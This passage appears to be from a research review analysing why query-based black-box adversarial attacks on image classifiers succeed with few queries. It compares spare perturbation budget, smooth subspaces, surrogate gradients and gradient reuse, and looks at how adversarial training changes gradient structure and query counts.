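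The equal performance is notable because, apart from the effect of centring, the leading principal components capture at least as much of the gradients they were computed from as any other subspace of the same size. One plausible explanation is that smoothness is nearly all the structure that 9,408 shared directions can capture. Another is that the components fit the surrogates' gradients at the sampled images much better than they fit the target's gradients at new images.

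*QEBA* suggests a version of the second explanation, that 280,000 gradients were too few for 150,528 dimensions. (The paper says the images came from the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000 images, so the actual sample size is unclear.) In the 2026 autoencoder study, principal components computed from 9,000 gradients of one network gave no clear gain even over the full space, which is consistent with small samples being part of the problem.

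*QEBA* also reports the share of the gradient captured by one subspace, but doesn't name the basis. A subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions contained half of the gradient's length, so $s=0.25$ and $sd/k=4$. *QEBA* reports that this raises the expected cosine from about 0.02 to about 0.06. Its formula gives 0.04, because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of directions, so a factor of 4 in directions only doubles it.

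The measured savings are smaller than a factor of 4. If we interpolate between the columns of query counts, the smooth bases needed about two thirds as many queries as the full space to reach the same success rate at the looser threshold, and slightly less than half as many at the stricter one. With $sd/k=4$, one would expect a saving of about a factor of 2 when every estimate uses 100 labels and the step lengths follow a fixed schedule, so the results fit the reported share reasonably well.

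But a share of 0.25 in 9,408 dimensions is a weak form of low rank. If a quarter of the gradients' squared length were spread evenly over the subspace and the rest evenly over the remaining 141,120 dimensions, the participation ratio $R_{\text{grad}}$ would be about 94,000. An attacker could therefore use a quarter as many queries even on a network whose gradients occupy most of the available dimensions.

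### Tiles and reused gradients

The bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues adds two kinds of prior knowledge to random probing. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it with two queries per step, instead of starting again at each new point. Its full version also forces the estimate to be constant within tiles of 6×6 pixels. This reduces the 268,203 dimensions of Inception-v3's input by a factor of about 36.

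The argument for reusing past gradients is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of a natural evolution strategies attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remained correlated even when the steps had length 4, which equals the entire typical perturbation budget. If the changes at successive steps were independent, gradients seven steps apart would have a cosine similarity of about 0.48.

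A better attack also succeeds on harder images, which raises its mean query count, so the versions need to be compared on the same images. Under ℓ∞, for example, reuse halved the failure rate but raised the mean over successful attacks from 1,735 queries to 1,781. The table therefore gives mean queries on the images where natural evolution strategies succeeded, with failure rates over all images in brackets.

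| Attack on Inception-v3 | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 1,735 (22.2%) | 2,938 (34.4%) |
| With reuse | 1,214 (11.6%) | 2,421 (30.4%) |
| With reuse and tiles | 703 (4.6%) | 999 (15.5%) |

Reuse cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.4 under ℓ∞ and 1.2 under ℓ2, and adding tiles cut it by a further factor of 1.7 and 2.4, respectively. The combined ℓ2 factor is 2.9, although Ilyas and colleagues describe it as 5 in the paper's text. They did not test tiles without reuse, so adding tiles first could divide the saving differently between the two.

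Reuse concerns one image at a time, so it is unrelated to the rank of gradients across images. Tiles, however, define the same subspace for every image. An ℓ2 saving of 2.4 implies an $sd/k$ between 2.4 and 5.9, depending on how much the fixed steps affect the query count, and so a captured share between 7% and 16%. The advantage again comes from a large subspace that captures a modest share.

The query saving also varies between networks. On VGG16 under ℓ2, the full method needed 1,219 queries on the common images, compared with 1,244 for natural evolution strategies, and it failed more often (17.2% against 11.6%). It averaged 594 queries over its own successes, so the 1,219 presumably counts failures at the limit of 10,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings for Inception-v3 and did not adjust them for VGG16.

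Differences in implementation can change query counts more than any of these effects. Ilyas and colleagues report a mean of 993 queries and a failure rate of 9.7% for the full bandit attack on ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues ran the attack with its default settings on the same architecture and report 5,251 queries and a failure rate of 19.5%. Query counts from different papers are therefore a poor basis for estimating $s$.

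### Weighing the explanations

The table gives a rough saving factor for each explanation on ImageNet. The first row is $1/\alpha^2$ for a budget of 4, calculated from the white-box distances. For the smooth directions, the factor is an implied $sd/k$. For the 2019 decision-based attack, this is the squared perturbation length without the subspace divided by the squared length with it. The other factors are ratios of query counts.

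| Explanation | Saving factor | Evidence | Requires directions shared across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare budget | 180 to 620 | White-box distances in Liu and colleagues (2019) | No |
| Smooth directions | 1.4 to 6 | SimBA, *QEBA*, tiles, Liu and colleagues (2019) | Yes |
| Surrogate's gradient at the same image | 1.8 to 2.5 | P-RGF | No |
| Reuse between steps | 1.2 to 1.4 | Bandit attack | No |
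| Gradient components, beyond smoothness | None visible | *QEBA* | Yes |

Spare perturbation budget explains most of the gap between the number of queries needed to estimate a full gradient and the number needed for an attack. The evidence is fairly strong for score-based attacks, because SimBA in the pixel basis succeeds on nearly every image by changing a few hundred values, without any knowledge of gradients. For decision-based attacks, the linear model predicts too few queries, and how the attacks approach the boundary matters a great deal.

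Smoothness is the only shared structure with a clear effect on query counts in these comparisons. It can be called low rank, since a fixed subspace captures more than its proportional share of the gradients at most images. But the attacker can find this subspace without learning it from any network, by assuming only that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives. The resulting saving is much smaller than the saving from the budget.

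Surrogates are the most promising source of further savings. Among the score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues compared, those that use a surrogate were the most query-efficient. But most of them compute the surrogate's gradient at the image under attack, and that gradient can help whatever the value of $R_{\text{grad}}$.

A small subspace might still capture a large share of the gradient. If 1,000 directions captured a quarter of every gradient's squared length, an attacker who knew them would need about ten measurements at $\alpha=0.05$. No attack discussed above comes close to that number using only a fixed linear subspace. This may be because no such subspace exists, or because a subspace estimated from surrogates doesn't transfer to the target.

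### The missing experiment

To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to measure $s$ on the attacked network and count queries in the same study. They could compare several bases with the same $k$, such as random directions, tiles, low frequencies, principal components of images, and principal components of gradients from a surrogate and from the target. For each basis, they would compute the target's gradients at images not used to choose it and record the captured share. They would then run the same attack with each basis, keeping the budget and the rule for step lengths fixed. All the measurements need white-box access, but only for a few thousand gradients.

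The comparison should also account for each image's distance to the boundary, especially if the study includes adversarially trained models, whose larger distances by themselves increase the number of queries needed. Measuring $s$ again at later steps would show whether a basis that fits gradients at the original images also fits gradients near the boundary.

If the linear account is right, the number of directions for all bases and images should follow a single curve when plotted against $\alpha^2k/s$. Bases built from the target's own gradients would be the most informative to test. If these bases captured much more than the smooth bases at $k=100$ or $k=1{,}000$ and cut the query count in proportion, then a small shared subspace would exist, and the problem so far would be in estimating it from surrogates. If they captured hardly more than the smooth bases, better surrogates and larger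 samples could not make gradient components much more useful than tiles.

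## Gradient structure and query cost of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training changes a network's gradients and makes the network harder to attack. If attacks on robust networks need more queries because the gradients share fewer directions, that would support the low-rank explanation. But adversarial training also moves the decision boundary away from the images, which increases the number of queries needed even if the gradients keep the same directions, so a higher query count alone is not enough to support the explanation.

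### Smaller gradients that follow the image

At each step, adversarial training perturbs the training images within a budget $\varepsilon$ to raise the loss as far as possible, then updates the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed images. For a small ℓ2 budget, the highest loss within reach is approximately

$$L(x,y)+\varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\hat g^\top H\hat g,$$

where $\hat g$ is the unit gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Lowering this sum favours a shorter gradient and less upward curvature along it.

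To first order, the distance $\rho$ to the boundary is the gap between the top two scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. Halving every logit halves both and leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so a shorter gradient doesn't always mean a more distant boundary. A shorter gradient also makes noisy scores a bigger problem for the attacker. If the gradient is a third as long, the noise term in the earlier estimate of the number of directions is nine times as large.

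The gradients also look different. Plotted as an image, the gradient of a standard network resembles noise, while that of a robust network tends to show recognisable parts of the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, explain this by supposing that images lie on a curved surface in pixel space, the data manifold. Let $P$ project onto the directions tangent to this surface at $x$, and $P^\perp$ onto the directions perpendicular to it. Tiny Gaussian noise $u$ changes the output by about $g\cdot u$, so

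$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot P^\perp u)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot u)^2}=\frac{\|P^\perp g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The paper's first theorem states that a network's sensitivity to leaving the manifold is equivalent to the share of its gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. This equivalence is close to an identity, and it does not explain why robust training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular.

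Srinivas and colleagues argue that shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient conflicts with the classification loss because it makes the classes harder to tell apart. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not, because no training images lie off the manifold. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks, but the claim is exact for a linear model with weight decay, since its weights are a weighted sum of training images.

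The experiments used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and two other methods, each at increasing strength. Sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily at first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. At high strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strength, as measured by their similarity to the direction that makes the image more probable under a generative model.

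These results don't establish that robust gradients lie mostly along the manifold. If the two kinds of noise had the same length, as the description suggests, equal sensitivity to both means that the average squared slope per direction is the same for both. With a tangent space of, say, 200 dimensions out of 3,072, the other 2,872 would account for 93% of the gradient's squared length. Tangent spaces also differ from image to image, so even perfectly aligned gradients would not share a small subspace unless the images themselves lay in one. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the span of the 216 principal components that contain 95% of their variance, aligned gradients would span at most 216 dimensions.

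### Two spectra that seem to disagree

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) compares gradients across images most directly. Gupta and colleagues formed a matrix whose columns were the one-step ℓ∞ perturbations $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for MNIST test images. The singular values decayed quickly for a standard network and more slowly for an adversarially trained one. A random vector from the span of the top five singular vectors fooled the standard network on 36% of other test images and the adversarially trained network on 1.7%. They conclude that the adversarially trained network's perturbations have no shared direction.

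The fooling rates are weak support for that conclusion, because they also depend on distance. Suppose that boundaries are flat, every image has the same $\alpha$, and the five-dimensional span captures a share $s$ of every normal. With $a=\alpha/\sqrt s$, a random vector from the span then succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac34a+\tfrac14a^3 .$$

This is 36% at $a=0.19$ and 1.7% at $a=0.85$. Moving the boundary about 4.5 times as far away would produce the whole drop, even if the subspace stayed the same. The model is crude because it uses ℓ2 distances while the experiment had an ℓ∞ bound, but it shows how sensitive the test is to distance.

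Each network also limits how often any perturbation can succeed. On a widely used robust MNIST network, the best attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues list causes errors on only about 12% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. If Gupta and colleagues' robust network was similar, their random vectors succeeded about a seventh as often as the best attack would have. On the standard network, an attack tailored to each image succeeded 97% of the time, so the random vectors' 36% is a little over a third of that. Relative to these limits, the gap between the networks shrinks from a factor of 21 to less than 3.

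The singular values are better evidence because they are computed from gradient signs, and sign vectors have nearly the same length at any distance from the boundary. However, Gupta and colleagues plot each value relative to the first. Suppose the leading direction's share of the total squared length falls from 50% to 10%, and the rest of the spectrum keeps its shape. Each of the other squared values grows by a factor of 1.8, but its ratio to the first grows ninefold. Weakening one shared direction would therefore make the whole curve appear to decay more slowly. Taking signs also distorts the spectrum, because a small gradient at a black border pixel counts as much as a large one inside the digit.

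Gradients can also be a poor guide to the perturbations that make an adversarially trained network misclassify images. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, using an ℓ2 budget of 2. Projected gradient descent with 100 random restarts left 59.8% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 16.7%. The spectrum of gradients at the original images may therefore not describe the directions in which robust networks are vulnerable.

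Gupta and colleagues also fitted a hyperplane to points on the boundary between each pair of classes. The fit was good ($R^2$ of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in the standard network and for none in the robust network. One hyperplane can fit points near many images only if the boundary has a similar orientation near all of them. The result is therefore compatible with adversarial training lowering curvature, since a boundary can be flatter near each image and still turn more between images. The robust network may also have had fewer boundary points, because the points came from successful one-step attacks, and a hyperplane in 784 dimensions needs many points for a reliable fit.

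Liu and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 on ImageNet. They measured how attacks change the singular values of an image's colour channels, and found that the relative changes clustered more tightly around zero for this network than for standard ones.

This quantity describes one image at a time and is not the rank of the perturbation. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the singular value $\sigma_i$ of a channel by $u_i^\top\delta v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors. If the largest singular value is 100 and a small one is 1, a rank-one perturbation of length 0.5 can change the first by 0.5% or the second by 50%, depending on its direction. Perturbations that follow the main structure of the image would therefore give small relative changes whatever their rank. A full-rank perturbation can leave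 all 224 singular values unchanged to first order, because the first-order changes depend on only 224 of its 50,176 components $u_i^\top\delta v_j$.

Liu and colleagues interpret the clustering inconsistently. They treat it as a sign of resistance to attack in robust networks, but they interpret similar clustering on CUB-200 as low rank, which they say makes a network easier to attack.

The conflict between the two spectra is therefore not real. Gupta and colleagues measured how perturbations vary across images, while Liu and colleagues measured how a perturbation changes the singular values of its own image. Perturbations that each follow their own image could easily produce both results. (The low dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues found for robust networks describe class regions and don't settle the matter either.)

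Whether robust gradients have a lower or higher effective rank than standard ones may depend on the measure. Suppose that half of a standard network's squared gradient length lies along one shared direction and the rest is spread evenly over the other 3,071. The participation ratio is then about 4, but capturing 95% of the squared length takes about 2,765 directions. Now suppose adversarial training replaced this with an even spread over 216 smooth directions. The spectrum would decay more slowly at the top but end much sooner, so the participation ratio would rise to 216 while the number of directions needed for 95% would fall to about 205.

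Some evidence supports each half of this picture. The MNIST spectrum is consistent with the loss of a shared direction, as are the two-layer examples of Vardi and colleagues and Li and colleagues, in which the more robust network has more gradient directions. A shift towards smooth directions is consistent with the Fourier transforms of gradients that Zheng and colleagues compared for three ImageNet architectures. The gradients of the standard versions had little content at certain frequencies, including very low ones, and those of the adversarially trained versions were concentrated at these frequencies. A basis of low-frequency patterns may therefore capture more of a robust network's gradient than of a standard network's, but nobody appears to have measured the captured share on both.

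### Query counts and failed attacks

Query counts might show indirectly whether the useful subspace has changed. The table gives results for Square Attack on standard ImageNet networks at two ℓ∞ budgets, and on an adversarially trained LeNet for MNIST. The means and medians cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Budget | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100.0% | 31 | 1 |
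| VGG-16, standard | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 99.5% | 424 | 115 |
| ResNet-50, standard | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100.0% | 73 | 11 |
| ResNet-50, standard | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 99.7% | 652 | 213 |
| Inception-v3, standard | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| Inception-v3, standard | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 94.6% | 1,013 | 391 |
| LeNet on MNIST, robust | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 13.0% | 299 | 52 |
| LeNet on MNIST, robust | ℓ2, 2 | 84.0% | 1,454 | 742 |

The success rates for the robust network include images that it misclassified without any attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues report no matching query counts for a standard MNIST network, so the table doesn't show how much adversarial training increased the number of queries needed.

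Averages over successful attacks can mislead, as the last two rows show. On the same network, the ℓ∞ attack failed nearly seven times out of eight and the ℓ2 attack about once in six. Yet the ℓ∞ attack's mean query count over successes is only a fifth as large, because its few successes come from the easiest images. If every failed attack used 10,000 queries, the ℓ∞ attack would use about 8,700 queries per image, or 67,000 per success. The ℓ2 attack would use about 2,800 per image, or 3,400 per success.

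More queries would not have helped with many of the failures. In a longer test with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, Square Attack left the accuracy of a robust MNIST network at 88.25% under the ℓ∞ budget, while the best white-box attack left it at 88.13%. Nearly all the images that survived Square Attack therefore also survived the white-box attack, and most of them may have no adversarial example within the budget.

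The same bias can reverse a ranking of attacks on a standard network. On Inception-v3 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the low-frequency version of SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where these two attacks and the bandit attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

Zheng and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, using targeted ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. The attacks used a similar number of queries on both kinds of network but succeeded much less often on the robust ones. Adding random noise to the inputs of a standard network mainly raised the number of queries rather than lowering the success rate. Attacks on the robust networks probably failed on many of the images that require a lot of queries, which removed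 those images from the average. The similar averages therefore don't show that adversarial training leaves the number of queries needed for an attack unchanged.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the number of queries needed per image follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 300 and a typical spread of a factor of four either way, and the attacker stops after 10,000 queries. The attack then succeeds on 99% of images, with a mean of about 690 queries per success.

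If training triples every boundary distance, each image needs nine times as many queries. The success rate falls to 83%, but the mean query count over successful attacks rises only fourfold, to about 2,800. If training increases every distance tenfold, each image needs a hundred times as many queries. The attack then succeeds on 21% of images, and the mean over successes is about 5,400, less than eight times the original.

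### Distance or effective rank

Tripling $\rho$ at a fixed budget triples $\alpha$, so the earlier estimate of $\alpha^2k/s$ directions grows by a factor of nine. In the earlier example, it would rise from 376 to about 3,390 without a subspace and from 10 to 90 with one, even though the gradient spectrum stays the same.

We can check this scaling against the table's ImageNet rows. Reducing the budget on a fixed network raises $\alpha$, as a more distant boundary would, without changing the gradients at the original images. Shrinking the budget from 0.05 to 4/255, a factor of 3.2, should require about ten times as many queries. The mean number of queries rose by a factor of 8.9 for ResNet-50, 13.7 for VGG-16 and 5.1 for Inception-v3.

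The agreement is decent for an attack that doesn't estimate gradients. The median query counts rose more, by factors of 16 to 115, probably because Square Attack's starting pattern of vertical stripes already fools the model on many images at the larger budget. On VGG-16, the median attack succeeded with a single query.

Under the linear model, a tenfold increase in queries on a robust network could thus come from either a boundary about three times as far away or a tenfold increase in $k/s$ alone. Yan and colleagues' Subspace Attack needed 31% more queries on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 than on the standard one. Either a boundary 15% further away or a 31% increase in $k/s$ would explain that difference.

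Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations rarely transfer between standard and robust networks. Distance to the decision boundary alone can't explain this, because perturbations made on a robust ConvNeXt also transferred less well to the standard ConvNeXt than those made on a standard network of another design. An attack that uses a standard surrogate may therefore need more queries on a robust target because the two networks' gradients are less similar at the same image, regardless of how the gradient spectrum across images has changed.

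Query counts alone therefore can't distinguish the effect of greater distance from that of a change in effective rank. Comparing the query counts for two bases on the same images could, because $\alpha^2$ cancels from their ratio and leaves $sd/k$. If low-frequency directions reduced the query count by a larger factor on a robust network than on a standard one, they would probably capture more of the robust network's gradients.

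The closest data are Liu and colleagues' results for HopSkipJump on CUB-200. The decoder helped about equally on the standard network and on one trained with TRADES, which was barely more robust. On two ImageNet networks that were more robust, the decoder lowered accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 from 58% to about 47% and from 76% to about 59%. They give no matching figures for standard versions of these networks, and they report accuracy and distances instead of mean query counts.

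Even comparing bases would need care at large distances. A subspace can reach a flat boundary only if $s\ge\alpha^2$, so the smooth subspace in *QEBA*, with a captured share of about a quarter, works only up to $\alpha=0.5$. On a standard ImageNet network, $\alpha$ is around 0.05 and the limit hardly matters. If adversarial training moved the boundary more than ten times as far away, attacks within this subspace would fail regardless of the number of queries, even with the same captured share.
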